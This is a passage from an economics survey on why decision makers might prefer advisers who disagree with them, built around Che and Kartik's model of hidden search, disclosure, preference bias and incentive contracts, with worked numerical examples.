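Their adviser has no interest in the truth and shares the decision maker's prior, so he gains nothing from a search whose results he must reveal. Che and Kartik's adviser would still search, both to reduce uncertainty and to persuade. In the engineers' example, making the search public reduces effort only slightly, and both of them benefit. Mandatory disclosure is therefore riskier when people search mainly because they can hide bad news. Xu and Suen cite Dahm, González and Porteiro (2009), in which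 pharmaceutical companies would run fewer clinical trials if they had to publish every result.

### Slanting and delaying evidence

Besides showing or hiding a result, real advisers can drop an awkward outlier, choose a flattering baseline or word a summary carefully. Che and Kartik discuss an adviser who can report a different signal s′ in place of s, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the two signals.

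A simple version has an exact solution. Suppose that he always has a signal, that she knows its weight ρ, and that slanting it costs him k(s′ − s)². In equilibrium he adds the same amount to every signal:

s′ − s = ρB/k

She knows this, subtracts the same amount from whatever he reports, and takes the action ρs, as if he had been candid. With μ = 1, ρ = 1/2 and k = 1, he adds 0.25 and she subtracts it. His effort doesn't change her action, but he cannot stop, because if he reported the plain signal, she would still subtract 0.25 and choose an action even lower than the one he objected to.

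Che and Kartik expect an adviser to slant more when he disagrees more and when his evidence is less precise, since precise evidence is harder to slant. He would then have another reason to improve his evidence, because she would discount it less. They argue this informally, and the claim about precision does not always hold in the simple version, where the slant equals ρ(1 − ρ)μ/k. If k is the same for every test, the slant is largest at ρ = 1/2 and shrinks for both better and poorer tests. It shrinks for poorer tests because she largely ignores their results, so he gains little by slanting them. An adviser with a poor test therefore has this extra reason to improve it only if k rises fast enough with precision.

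In that version she can undo the slant completely because she knows exactly how large it is. Other kinds of manipulation do more damage. In Skreta and Perez-Richet's *Test Design Under Falsification*, an agent can secretly falsify what goes into a test, at a cost. When there are many possible states, even the test that is best for the decision maker leads to some falsification. In *Memory Manipulation* (2026), a sender can manipulate instead of disclosing, and a decision maker who is hard to convince infers that a sender who manipulates has weak evidence. This inference resembles the prejudice effect, but the senders with the weakest evidence still manipulate.

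An adviser can also delay disclosing evidence. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) studies evidence that arrives over time about a changing state. If the evidence is undated, the adviser may hold back even favorable evidence and release it only when the receiver's belief has fallen low enough. Requiring dates can make the adviser disclose it sooner. A dated test log would therefore be more useful to the chief engineer than an undated one, even though her colleague could not fake either.

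### Choosing what not to learn

Che and Kartik's adviser chooses how hard to look but has no control over what he finds. In several later models, he secretly chooses what kind of evidence to look for. In Escudé's *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2024), the adviser can learn, without effort, as much or as little as he likes about a yes-or-no question, and he wants the decision maker to put a higher probability on "yes". Rules then limit what he can say, depending on what he has learned. If these rules allow him to prove at least some news that is better than her prior, she gives every message the least favourable reading it allows, and in equilibrium she learns everything that he learned. He can still influence her by not looking for evidence that might hurt his case.

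If the adviser cannot prove any good news, his preferred equilibrium is one in which he learns nothing and tells the decision maker nothing. Escudé also finds that the best rule for the decision maker is to accept only conclusive proof that the answer is yes and leave every weaker claim unverifiable. Weaker claims then do the adviser no good, so he learns the full answer and reveals it.

Full disclosure returns in this model because the adviser is ignorant only by choice, whereas in Che and Kartik's model he may have been unlucky. The engineers could be in either situation. If the colleague runs a standard test that sometimes gives no result, he may hide the results he does get. If he designs the test himself, the chief engineer also has to ask which tests he decided not to run.

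Choosing in secret does not always help the person who chooses. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, study sellers who can pay for a test and then decide whether to disclose the result. In equilibrium, the sellers' choices of test and of what to disclose minimize the value that buyers put on an undisclosed asset. DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate such a market. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the sender also chooses simple evidence, but does so because more precise evidence costs more.

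## How much disagreement serves the decision maker

If the chief engineer could choose her colleague by his opinion, one who disagreed with her more would work harder but be less candid. Whether she gains overall depends on whether the disagreement affects how hard he works.

### Fixed effort and chosen effort

Suppose first that finding evidence doesn't depend on the adviser's effort, so the test rig runs by itself and gives a result 36% of the time, whoever reads it. Che and Kartik prove in their second proposition that a like-minded adviser is then better than any other. He shows the decision maker everything, while an adviser with a different opinion hides some results. Extra evidence cannot make her worse off on average, because she could always ignore it. In the running example, with σ₀² = σ₁² = 1, she expects a loss of 0.82 with a like-minded adviser and 0.86 with one whose opinion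 is μ = 1.

The ranking changes when the adviser chooses his effort. Che and Kartik state in their fourth proposition that there is always some adviser with a different opinion who serves the decision maker better than a like-minded one. The table gives her expected loss, calculated under her own prior, with the same cost of effort as before. With no adviser, she expects a loss of 1.00.

| Adviser's opinion μ | Chance of a signal, private search | Her loss, private search | Her loss, public search |
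|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

A like-minded adviser removes about 0.09 of the decision maker's loss. An adviser with μ = 1 removes about 0.14, even though he hides some of what he finds.

### Why a little disagreement always helps

The proof compares how fast the benefit and the harm grow as μ rises from zero. The adviser's gain from persuasion is proportional to μ², so his extra effort and its value to the decision maker also grow roughly as μ².

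The harm from hiding grows more slowly at first. The range of signals he hides is 2μσ₁²/σ₀² wide, so the chance that a signal falls in it is roughly proportional to μ. The signals in that range are close to zero, so missing one shifts her action by an amount proportional to μ and lowers her payoff by an amount proportional to μ². Multiplying the chance by this loss gives a harm proportional to μ³.

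In the example, when μ is small, the extra effort benefits the decision maker by about 0.10μ² and the hiding harms her by about 0.03μ³. At μ = 0.1 the benefit is about thirty times the harm. At μ = 1 it is still a little more than twice the harm (0.09 against 0.04).

The argument does not depend on the example's numbers. It works for a poor test as well as a good one, though the range of opinions over which the decision maker is sure to gain may be narrower. It also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria, which does not arise when the difference of opinion is small.

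Che and Kartik do not show how much disagreement is best. If the search is public, nothing is hidden and the decision maker should pick the most extreme adviser available. In the private version of the example, her loss also keeps falling as disagreement grows, up to the largest value in the table, but opinions that far apart are hard to imagine between colleagues. At μ = 3, each engineer thinks there is only about a 1 in 700 chance that the state is as far out as the other's best guess. Two people who knew this would probably wonder whether they had understood the question the same way.

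### A ceiling on effort

In the private version, more disagreement does not always help the decision maker. Suppose effort cannot raise the chance of a signal above 40%, and it costs p²/(1 − p/0.4), which is the earlier cost function with the ceiling lowered from 1 to 0.4. Her expected loss falls from 0.933 with a like-minded adviser to 0.918 at μ = 1, rises to 0.921 at μ = 2, and falls to 0.913 at μ = 3.

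The decision maker does worse with an adviser at μ = 2 than with one at μ = 1. The adviser at μ = 1 already works fairly close to the maximum, so the larger disagreement raises his chance of getting a signal only from 21% to 28%, while he hides a good deal more. Above μ = 2, the hiding levels off because he already conceals nearly every signal below a certain point, and the small remaining increases in effort make more disagreement useful to her again. The gain from disagreement is small throughout, so when evidence is scarce, choosing a dissenter helps less than the first table suggests.

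### A decision maker who ignores unwelcome evidence

So far, the chief engineer has taken in every result her colleague has shown her. Psychologists have found that people tend to read inconclusive evidence as confirming what they already believe, a habit known as confirmation bias. Che and Kartik add this bias to the public version of their model, following Rabin and Schrag (1999). The further a signal is from the decision maker's prior, the more likely she is to overlook it or mistake it for a signal of zero. She is unaware of this bias, but the adviser knows about it.

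An adviser with an extreme opinion expects extreme signals, so he expects the decision maker to overlook many of them. This reduces what he can gain by searching, and the reduction is largest for advisers who disagree with her most.

Suppose she takes in a signal s with probability e^(−s²/12), so that she notices a signal of 1 about 92% of the time and a signal of 4 about 26% of the time. A like-minded adviser finds a signal with probability 0.13, and an adviser with μ = 2 finds one with probability 0.39. This probability peaks at 0.48 when μ is about 3.9 and then declines, and at μ = 8 the adviser works little harder than a like-minded one. So there is now a best amount of disagreement, and it would be smaller if she were more biased. Che and Kartik conclude that some disagreement still helps as long as the bias is not too strong.

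### Doubt about the adviser's competence

An unbiased decision maker may also discount surprising evidence if she is unsure how good her adviser is. Suppose the chief engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that her colleague set up the rig badly, in which case its readings are pure noise, spread three times as widely as she expects from a good test. If he shows her a signal of 2, she still thinks it 92% likely that the rig works, and she moves her estimate to 0.92. If he shows her a signal of 4, she thinks it only 44% likely that the rig works, and she moves her estimate to 0.87, slightly less than she would after the weaker signal.

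A colleague who expects a signal of 4 therefore has less reason to look for it. Che and Kartik again expect the best adviser to be less extreme than before, though still not like-minded unless the doubt is large. They therefore predict that where advisers have not yet established their expertise, leaders should appoint people whose opinions are closer to their own. Leaders who are very sure of their own views should do the same, because they will more readily blame an unwelcome result on the adviser who reported it. They suggest that this could explain why some leaders surround themselves with dissenters and others do not. They mention the contrast the press drew between Barack Obama's first cabinet and George W. Bush's, but they do not test the idea.

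Even when everyone knows how competent an adviser is, a leader may not want the most competent one. *Competence and Advice* (Denisenko, Hafer and Landa, 2024) studies an official who wants policy to stay nearer the status quo than the leader does, and who receives a small reward for any evidence he hands over. The leader reacts more strongly to evidence from a competent official, so a competent official has more to lose by revealing it and withholds more of it. If the reward is small enough, the leader does better with an official of limited ability. Denisenko and colleagues note that the result reverses when the actions the two people want differ by the same amount for every signal. This is the case for the two engineers, where a better test narrows the range of results the colleague hides.

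### Yes-or-no decisions

If the decision maker can choose any number, an adviser's opinion is moderate or extreme only relative to hers. When she has just two options, his opinion also determines how unsure he is about which is better, and this affects how much he wants to know.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A president must appoint someone to choose between two policies, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the first is right. Everyone gets 1 from the right policy and 0 from the wrong one, and the appointee can learn which is right with some effort. If he shares her belief, he expects to be right 80% of the time without learning anything, so learning is worth only 0.2 to him. It is also worth 0.2 to someone who is 80% sure of the second policy, but 0.5 to someone who thinks both are equally likely to be right. If the effort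 is equivalent to losing 0.3, only experts whose belief in the first policy lies between 30% and 70% will learn which is right.

In this case the decision maker wants an undecided adviser, whose opinion differs from hers without opposing it. In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, the adviser also chooses what kind of evidence to gather. His choice reflects his prior beliefs, so if they differ too much from hers, he reaches decisions she dislikes. The best adviser therefore leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. If she already thinks the two policies are equally likely to be the better one, no adviser serves her better than one who agrees with her. Ilinov and colleagues also find that the same adviser is best whether he makes the decision or only recommends one.

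Ilinov and colleagues also question how far Che and Kartik's result would carry over to an adviser who can shape his evidence freely, instead of only choosing how hard to look. They conjecture that disagreement would probably lead him to gather different evidence rather than more of it. This would matter most for jobs in which the adviser designs the tests himself.

### The wage a dissenter asks for

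The losses in the first table leave out the cost of effort, which the adviser bears. If the chief engineer has to persuade him to take the job, she may have to compensate him for part of that cost with a fixed wage. The wage does not change how hard he works once he has accepted, but it could make a hard-working dissenter too expensive to hire.

The payment an adviser asks for depends on what he expects to happen if he refuses the job. In the public version of the example, with money measured in the same units as the adviser's loss, an adviser with μ = 1 expects to lose 1.75 if he takes the job, counting his effort. He expects to lose 1.77 if he refuses and the job goes to someone who shares the chief engineer's opinion, because that person will not look very hard and the chief engineer will probably stay at what the dissenter considers the wrong action. So the dissenter will do the work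 for nothing. An adviser who shares the chief engineer's opinion, and could leave the job to someone just like himself, would ask for 0.04 to cover his effort. In this case, the dissenter is both more useful and cheaper.

Suppose the dissenter expects that if he declines the job, someone who shares his opinion will take it. The work will get done without him, so he asks for his full cost of effort, 0.17. The decision maker pays 0.125 more than she would for a like-minded adviser and reduces her expected loss by 0.075. Hiring him is worthwhile only if she would give up about 1.7 times as much money as he would for the same improvement in the decision. For an adviser with μ = 0.5, the ratio is about 1.2, and it approaches 1 as the disagreement shrinks.

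Che and Kartik prove the general version for public or perfectly informative signals. Some difference of opinion remains best if the decision maker cares more about the decision, relative to money, than her advisers do. It also remains best if advisers close to her view expect her to rely on someone even closer if they refuse. Employers usually meet the first condition, since a wrong product costs the firm far more than it costs an engineer.

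### Paying for evidence instead

All of this assumes that the decision maker cannot reward the adviser for what he finds. If she can, she might prefer to hire someone who agrees with her and pay him to look.

In the engineers' example, a like-minded adviser would search as hard as a publicly observed one with μ = 1 if the decision maker paid him 0.75 for each signal. He would then find a signal a third of the time, so she would pay 0.25 on average for an improvement of 0.075, which the dissenter gives her without a bonus. A bonus can replace disagreement, but one this large would be worth paying only if she cared a great deal about the decision.

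A bonus also works well on an adviser who disagrees, because it discourages hiding. With μ = 1, the most he can gain by hiding a signal is B² = 0.25. If the decision maker pays him 0.25 for each signal he shows her, he shows all of them, so when he shows nothing, she knows he found nothing. His chance of finding a signal stays at about 37%, and her expected loss falls from 0.86 to 0.82. The same bonus paid to a like-minded adviser would leave her with a loss of 0.88. Her average payment is higher for the adviser who disagrees, about 0.09 against 0.06, because he finds signals more often.

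### Contracts for opinions nobody can check

The bonus relies on hard evidence. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) ask what a decision maker can buy when the adviser's findings are soft, meaning he could report anything. She doesn't see how he investigated or what he found, but the truth eventually comes out, and she can base his pay on how his report compares with it.

Suppose the two technologies look equally promising to both engineers. The colleague can run a test that is right with probability x, which costs him 2(x − ½)², and then reports the result to the chief engineer. She pays him 1 if the technology he names is the better one and nothing otherwise. His expected pay is x, so he improves the test until a little more accuracy would cost him as much as it earns, at x = 0.75. He also reports honestly, because naming the other technology would earn him the payment only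 a quarter of the time.

The difficulty is that she pays him 0.75 on average for a test that costs him only 0.125. If she can charge him a flat 0.625 for the job, so that he gains 0.375 when he is right and pays 0.625 when he is wrong, his expected pay falls to 0.125. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove more generally that if the adviser does not mind risk and can face large enough penalties, a suitable contract will make him gather practically any information she wants and report it truthfully, at no more than it would cost her if she could watch him work.

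Where those conditions hold, the decision maker does not need a difference of opinion to get effort from her adviser. But each condition can fail. Employees seldom agree to pay their employer when a forecast goes wrong. Without such penalties, she overpays unless she asks for little information, the information is easy to gather, or his other job prospects are good enough that she would have to pay him well anyway. If he dislikes risk, any contract that motivates him to gather information must pay him more than the effort alone would require, because his pay must depend on the outcome.

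The contract also needs an outcome that both sides can verify, but the firm may build only one of the two technologies and never find out how the other would have done. Whitmeyer and Zhang call the situation hopeless if the decision maker has no source of information other than the adviser. If she has some private information, she can tie his pay to her decision, as baseball clubs do when they reward a scout whose recommended player makes the team. Whitmeyer and Zhang show by example that such contracts may fail to buy some kinds of information, may leave the adviser with a larger surplus, and may distort the decision, because she now has to pay him if she chooses one option but not if she chooses the other.

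### Contracts for hard evidence

*Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) studies a buyer who pays an expert for hard evidence. Its motivating examples include paying mathematicians to write original problems. There are two possible states, and the expert starts with a private belief about which is true. She reports this belief, picks one state to look for proof of, and decides how hard to look. Her effort q costs her kq²/2 and is the probability that she finds proof if the state she picked is true. The buyer cannot penalize her, and she does not care what the buyer decides.

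Even if the buyer knows the adviser's belief, he has to pay twice the cost of her effort. He can pay only when she succeeds, and a reward large enough to make her try is worth more to her on average than her effort costs. He therefore buys half the effort he would choose if he could direct her work himself, unless effort is already at its maximum.

The buyer and the expert also disagree about where she should look. He wants her to look for proof of the state she thinks less likely, since that proof would change his decision. She would rather look where she expects to find something. If her belief is private, he cannot solve this by offering different rewards for different reported beliefs, because she would report whichever belief brought the reward she preferred.

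Zou finds that the best contract pays only for evidence and ignores the expert's reported belief when setting the payment. If the search cost k is below about 0.10, the buyer offers equal rewards for proof of either state. Every expert then looks for proof of what they already believe, but they search hard enough that finding nothing is also informative. If k is higher, the buyer does better by rewarding proof of only one state, even though he values both equally. This leads some experts to look for evidence against their own beliefs, and the buyer pays less often. At the search cost where the two contracts are equally good, switching to the one-sided reward lowers the share of searches that end in a payment from 73% to 45% and raises the reward from about 0.16 to 0.19. When k is above about 0.28, the buyer also pays some experts for proof that never changes his mind.

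### What is left of the case for disagreement

Disagreement serves little purpose when the decision maker can write the contracts in *Buying Opinions* and the adviser can bear the penalties. In other cases, such as when an audience has no contract with the adviser, it is still a cheap way to motivate the adviser. In the model of Ilinov and colleagues, choosing an expert with the right beliefs works as well as paying him according to the action he takes, and it costs the decision maker nothing. Adding payments that depend on the outcome doesn't improve the result further.

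A motivated adviser can also make a contract cheaper. Whitmeyer and Zhang show that an adviser's own interest in the information acts like a lower cost of gathering it, and that their results still hold. They assume, though, that he and the decision maker start from the same prior. If their priors differ, a payment that depends on which technology wins is also a bet between them, and he may accept terms that she thinks are bad for him. Zou leaves experts who care about the buyer's decision to future work, but notes that they would have their own reasons to pursue or conceal particular findings. Economists therefore know much about paying indifferent experts and about unpaid advisers with opinions, but less about paid advisers who also want to persuade.

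## Differences of opinion compared with differences of preference

So far, the two engineers have wanted the same thing. Now suppose the colleague hopes to run the laboratory that the first technology needs. Che and Kartik represent this stake by a number b, the adviser's *preference bias*. In any state ω, he wants the action ω + b, so his loss is (a − ω − b)². If b = 0.5, he wants the budget tilted half a unit further towards the first technology than the facts justify, even if he knows the facts perfectly. The decision maker knows his bias and has none herself. He may also have an opinion μ that differs from hers.

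### The same effect on hiding

After a signal s, the decision maker still wants ρs, while the adviser wants ρs + (1 − ρ)μ + b. The interim bias is now

B = (1 − ρ)μ + b

Which signals he hides and how she interprets his silence depend only on B and on the effort she expects from him. In the running example, where ρ is one half, suppose one colleague shares her opinion but has b = 0.5, and another has no stake but has the opinion μ = 1. If she expects the same effort from both, they therefore hide the same signals.

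Better evidence would make it possible to tell the two colleagues apart. With the precise test from earlier (σ₁² = 1/4), the hidden range shrinks from 2 to 0.5 for the colleague with a different opinion, but only to 1.25 for the colleague with a stake. With a perfect test, the colleague with a different opinion would hide nothing, but the colleague with a stake would still have a hidden range of width 1, because no evidence about the technologies changes his wish to run the laboratory.

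### A different effect on effort

The two colleagues do not search equally hard. Take public search first. Without a signal, the decision maker chooses 0 and the adviser wants μ + b, so he expects a loss of σ₀² + (μ + b)². With a signal, he expects a loss of σ̃² + B². The difference is his gain from a signal:

(σ₀² − σ̃²) + (2ρ − ρ²)μ² + 2ρbμ

The first two terms are the familiar gains from reducing uncertainty and persuasion. Che and Kartik call the third *reinforcement*. It is positive when the adviser's opinion and preference pull in the same direction and negative when they pull in opposite directions.

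If μ = 0, both terms containing b or μ vanish, so a preference bias alone adds nothing to his effort. The colleague with b = 0.5 wants her action to be 0.5 higher than it is. He shares her prior, so he expects a signal to leave her action at 0 on average, and he will still want it to be 0.5 higher. His loss from the gap is 0.25 with or without a signal. A colleague with μ = 1 works harder because he expects a signal to halve the gap between them.

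### Small and large preference biases

When the search is private, a preference bias does give the adviser a reason to look. He can show the results that help him and hide many of those that don't. Showing a result also avoids the unfavourable conclusion the decision maker would draw if he stayed silent. The table gives the outcome for advisers who share her opinion, with the same variances and cost of effort as before.

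| Preference bias b | Chance of a signal p | Her expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.918 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.884 |

An adviser with a small bias leaves the decision maker slightly worse off than a like-minded adviser would, and one with a large bias leaves her better off. An adviser with μ = 1 and no stake has the same interim bias as an adviser with b = 0.5. This adviser with no stake finds a signal 36% of the time and leaves her with a loss of 0.859.

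A small difference of opinion always helps because the extra effort grows roughly as μ² while the harm from hiding grows as μ³. With a small preference bias b, the adviser's only extra reasons to search are the ability to hide results and the wish to avoid prejudice. Both grow as b³, as does the harm from hiding, so a small bias can help or hurt. In this example, the harm is about 1.6 times the benefit when b is small.

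Che and Kartik plot a similar example with σ₀² = 0.5 and σ₁² = 1. The decision maker's payoff falls as b moves away from zero, then rises, eventually exceeding what she would get from a like-minded adviser. They say a biased adviser becomes the better choice at about b = 1.4. Solving the model's equations with those variances gives about 0.75 instead, though the pattern is the same. Either way, she should choose the like-minded adviser if the only biased ones available have small biases.

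The decision maker also does better to let the adviser with b = 2 search in private, whereas she always preferred a public search in the examples with a difference of opinion. If she made his search public, he would work no harder than a like-minded adviser, and her loss would rise from 0.884 to 0.908. Xu and Suen's adviser, who also shared the decision maker's prior, similarly searched only because he could hide bad news.

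### Zealots and skeptics

Che and Kartik call an adviser with a stake in the decision a *zealot* if he expects evidence to move the decision maker toward what he wants, and a *skeptic* if he doubts that it will. Suppose a colleague wants to run the laboratory. He is a zealot if he believes in the first technology and a skeptic if he suspects that the second is better.

The table compares three colleagues who all have b = 1.

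| | Zealot (μ = 1) | No difference of opinion (μ = 0) | Skeptic (μ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between their preferred actions before a signal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap after a signal (B) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a signal, public search | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Chance of a signal, private search | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Her expected loss, private search | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The zealot expects a signal to cut the gap from 2 to 1.5. Because the loss is squared, this reduces his expected loss by 1.75, in addition to the 0.5 that any adviser gains from reduced uncertainty. The skeptic initially agrees with her choice of 0, because his stake raises the action he prefers by 1 and his opinion lowers it by 1. He expects a signal to lower her action to −0.5 while he still wants 0, so evidence would create a disagreement. That would add 0.25 to his expected loss, so he has only half as much reason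 to search as a like-minded adviser.

If the skeptic had a stronger stake, say b = 1.5 with μ = −1, his gain from a public signal would be −0.25, so he would avoid the search even if it took no effort.

Che and Kartik prove that replacing a skeptic with a zealot who has the same stake and an equal but opposite opinion always raises effort. In this example, the zealot also hides signals over a range three times as wide, 6 rather than 2. But the decision maker thinks results in the extra part of that range are very unlikely, so she expects the skeptic and the zealot each to hide about 40% of what they find. She does much better with the zealot because he puts in more effort.

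### The adviser who hides nothing

A difference of preference can also cancel out a difference of opinion. If b = −(1 − ρ)μ, the interim bias is zero, and the adviser has no reason to hide anything.

In the running example, this means a colleague with μ = 1 and b = −0.5. He expects the first technology to win but wants the firm to spend less on it than the facts justify, perhaps because his own team would have to do the work. Before any test, he wants an action of 0.5. After a signal s, he believes the right action is 0.5s + 0.5, but because of his stake he wants 0.5 less than that. He therefore wants 0.5s, as the chief engineer does. He shows her everything he finds, so she can take silence to mean that he found nothing.

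He still has more reason to search than a like-minded adviser. Their preferred actions differ by 0.5 before a signal and are the same after it, which is worth an extra 0.25 to him. He therefore gains 0.75 from a signal, compared with 0.5 for a like-minded adviser, so he finds one 24% of the time rather than 18%, and her loss falls from 0.908 to 0.878. In general, his extra gain from a signal is ρ²μ².

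Che and Kartik show that, for a given interim bias, the decision maker always does better with an adviser whose opinion differs more from hers and whose preference offsets that difference. If the pool of advisers were unlimited, she could keep this bias at zero while choosing advisers with ever more extreme opinions. They expect that in practice the pool is limited and that the best adviser in it may still have some interim bias.

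The preference that stops an adviser from hiding results also reduces his motivation. When μ = 1, the decision maker does better with a dissenter who has no stake and hides some results than with the adviser who hides nothing. Her loss with the dissenter is 0.859. At μ = 2 the two are about equally good, and at μ = 3 the adviser who hides nothing is slightly better.

The two biases also cancel for only one quality of test. If the firm bought the precise test, the colleague's opinion would matter less after a signal, but his stake would matter as much as before. B would be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and he would start to hide results that moderately favoured the first technology. An employer who wanted complete candour would have to find someone whose opinion and stake exactly offset each other, and then keep using the same quality of test.

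### Biased advisers for yes-or-no decisions

In several other models, an adviser whose preferences differ from the decision maker's is also the better choice, but for different reasons. In many of these models she can only say yes or no.

In *Producing and Manipulating Information* (2003, published in the *Economic Journal* in 2005), Dur and Swank study a policy maker who must approve a project or keep the status quo. The policy maker and the adviser each have their own view of the project's average benefit to the public, and an unknown shock raises or lowers the actual benefit. The adviser investigates the shock and makes a recommendation. The policy maker cannot check the adviser's effort or findings, and the adviser himself does not know whether his signal is accurate or pure noise. Their views of the average benefit still differ once the shock is known, so in practice this is a difference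 of preference.

An adviser works hardest when he thinks the project is about as good as the status quo. Suppose the shock is equally likely to be +1 or −1. An adviser who thinks the average benefit is zero gains 0.5 on average from learning the shock, because he can then recommend the project only when it is worth having. An adviser who thinks the average benefit is 0.5 gains only 0.25, and one who thinks it is 1 gains nothing, because neither shock would change his recommendation.

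The policy maker therefore has to choose between an adviser who will work hard and one who shares her view and will recommend what she would want. Dur and Swank find that a policy maker who leans towards the project should appoint someone who leans the same way, but less strongly. If she leans neither way, she should appoint someone like herself. Ilinov and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about differences of belief, including for decisions with more than two options. Che and Kartik point out that in their model, where the action can be any number, no adviser is moderate in this sense, and some difference of opinion helps whatever the decision maker's own opinion.

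Dur and Swank's recommendation changes if the policy maker can verify the evidence. A policy maker who leans towards the project should then appoint an adviser who strongly opposes it. He knows that she will approve it unless he finds convincing evidence against it, so he works hard to find some. Like Che and Kartik's dissenter, he searches in order to change her decision.

In Che and Kartik's model, when the search is public, a stake in the decision does not by itself give the adviser a motive to look for evidence that might persuade the decision maker. If she is setting a budget, evidence for his side makes her raise it and evidence against his side makes her cut it. An adviser who shares her prior expects the cuts to offset the increases. A stake alone can motivate him if she is about to reject a project he wants. He can only gain from more evidence then, because bad news leaves her decision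 unchanged while good news might win her over.

### Why the best experts may be more extreme than the decision maker

In *Costly Expertise*, Gerardi and Yariv (2007) also study a yes-or-no choice, but everyone sees the experts' findings, and only their effort is hidden. A manager must continue or abort a project that is equally likely to be great or inferior. She minds continuing an inferior project more than aborting a great one, so without advice she aborts. She can choose experts who weigh the two mistakes differently. Each expert must exert effort to get a signal, and a more accurate signal takes more effort.

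If she hires only one expert and follows his signal, his preferences don't affect how accurate he chooses to be. A small improvement in accuracy reduces both kinds of mistake equally, and in the model the harms of the two mistakes add up to the same total for every expert, so every expert benefits equally from the improvement. If the project were more likely to be great than inferior, an expert who cared only about not aborting great projects would work hardest, because he would more often be wrong about a great project than an inferior one.

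With two experts, preferences matter even at equal odds. The manager continues only if both signals are favourable, so one expert's signal affects her decision only when the other's is favourable. The project is then more likely than not to be great, and a wrong signal would probably stop a great project. She therefore wants both experts to care only about that mistake, so their preferences lean the opposite way from hers and are more extreme.

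Gerardi and Yariv find that consulting these experts one after the other works best if the effort needed for accuracy rises in a suitable way. If the first signal is unfavourable, the decision-maker aborts at once. Otherwise she asks the second expert, who works harder because he knows that his signal will determine her decision. But if she is so cautious that even two favourable signals would not change her mind, the experts have no reason to work and she should hire neither.

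In Gerardi and Yariv's model, experts cannot hide anything, so the manager can choose them solely for the effort they will make. In the version of Che and Kartik's model where findings are private, the chief engineer also has to consider what a colleague who strongly disagrees with her would hide.

### When a contrarian is the better choice

In *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, Evans and Reiche (2022) compare two kinds of biased expert. A *contrarian* has a preference bias against the decision that the decision maker would make based on her prior alone, and a *conformist* has a bias towards it. This distinction applies only if there is a starting decision for the expert to favour or oppose. In Che and Kartik's model, an adviser who shares the decision maker's prior is equally useful to her whether his preference bias is positive or negative.

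Evans and Reiche find that whether a conformist or a contrarian expert is better depends partly on the shape of the decision maker's prior. If the prior is symmetric and the expert is fully informed or can easily get detailed information, a conformist is better when the prior has one peak and a contrarian is better when it has two.

A simple case suggests why. Suppose the firm gains x by adopting a new technology, and the decision maker expects x to be −1, so without advice she would reject it. An expert who knows x decides for her. A conformist adopts only if x is above 0.5, so he wrongly rejects the technology when x is between 0 and 0.5. A contrarian adopts whenever x is above −0.5, so he wrongly adopts it when x is between −0.5 and 0.

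If her prior is a bell curve centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the contrarian's mistakes lie nearer the peak, so the contrarian makes a mistake 15% of the time and the conformist 9%. If her prior is instead an equal mixture of two such curves, centred on −3 and 1, the technology is probably either very bad or fairly good, and x is less likely to be near its average of −1. The contrarian then makes a mistake about 5% of the time and the conformist about 8%.

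The case for a contrarian is stronger when the expert has to search. Evans and Reiche find that if the expert can acquire only coarse information, a contrarian acquires more of it on average, which makes him the better choice. He is also better when the evidence is verifiable, because he has less incentive to hide evidence that goes against his own preference. In the engineers' example, by contrast, the colleague with a larger interim bias is willing to hide worse news.

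Che and Kartik cite a related point by Hori (2008) about paying an agent to assess a new project that is unlikely to be profitable. An unbiased agent may recommend against the project without investigating it, so an agent who is biased towards adoption can cost less to motivate.

### Bias that comes with stronger motivation

An adviser may also work harder because he cares more about the decision, even if he does not disagree with anyone. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2004), a draft of his 2007 article, Canice Prendergast argues that many public officials work hard because they care about their jobs, not because of how they are paid, and that agencies should therefore employ biased officials. Some agencies do best with officials who favour clients more than the agency's principal does, and others with officials who are more hostile to clients than the principal is.

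Che and Kartik describe a case in which nobody's interests conflict and society would appoint officials who care more about their clients than the average citizen does, simply because they would work harder to reach good decisions. In the engineers' model, a like-minded colleague who minded mistakes two and a half times as much would gain 1.25 from a signal instead of 0.5. He would search as hard as a publicly observed dissenter with μ = 1, and he would hide nothing even in private. A firm that could recognise such a colleague would have little reason to look for a dissenter.

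Prendergast finds that the people who choose to join an agency need not have the bias it wants, and that they are likely to fall into two contrasting groups.

In a model by Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2008), the benefit of differing preferences depends on the decision maker's effort as well as the agent's. Che and Kartik report that an organisation can gain from such differences when the two people's efforts are complements, meaning that more effort by one makes the other's more productive. The engineers' model has no such link because only the colleague searches. A firm can also create opposing interests by rewarding advocates for each side, which motivates them even if they began with no opinion or stake.

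## Whether to let the adviser decide

So far the chief engineer has made the decision herself, but she could instead hand it to her colleague, who will know more than she does if his search succeeds. The best-known economic account of this choice comes from Aghion and Tirole (1997). As Che and Kartik summarise it, an adviser with a conflict of interest may make choices the decision maker dislikes if he is given the decision, but he also has more reason to gather information, because nobody can overrule him when he uses it.

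Che and Kartik reply that giving an adviser the authority to decide can also reduce his initiative. Much of a dissenting adviser's effort comes from wanting to persuade the decision maker, and he loses that motive when he makes the decision himself.

### Three effects of handing over the decision

Suppose the search is public, so both engineers see whatever the colleague finds. If the colleague decides, he chooses ρs + (1 − ρ)μ after a signal and μ without one. Che and Kartik divide the consequences of letting him decide into three effects.

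If the adviser decides, the decision maker loses control of the choice. Judged by her prior, his choice after a signal differs by B from the one she would make, so her expected loss rises from σ̃² to σ̃² + B². Without a signal, his choice differs from hers by μ, so her expected loss rises from σ₀² to σ₀² + μ².

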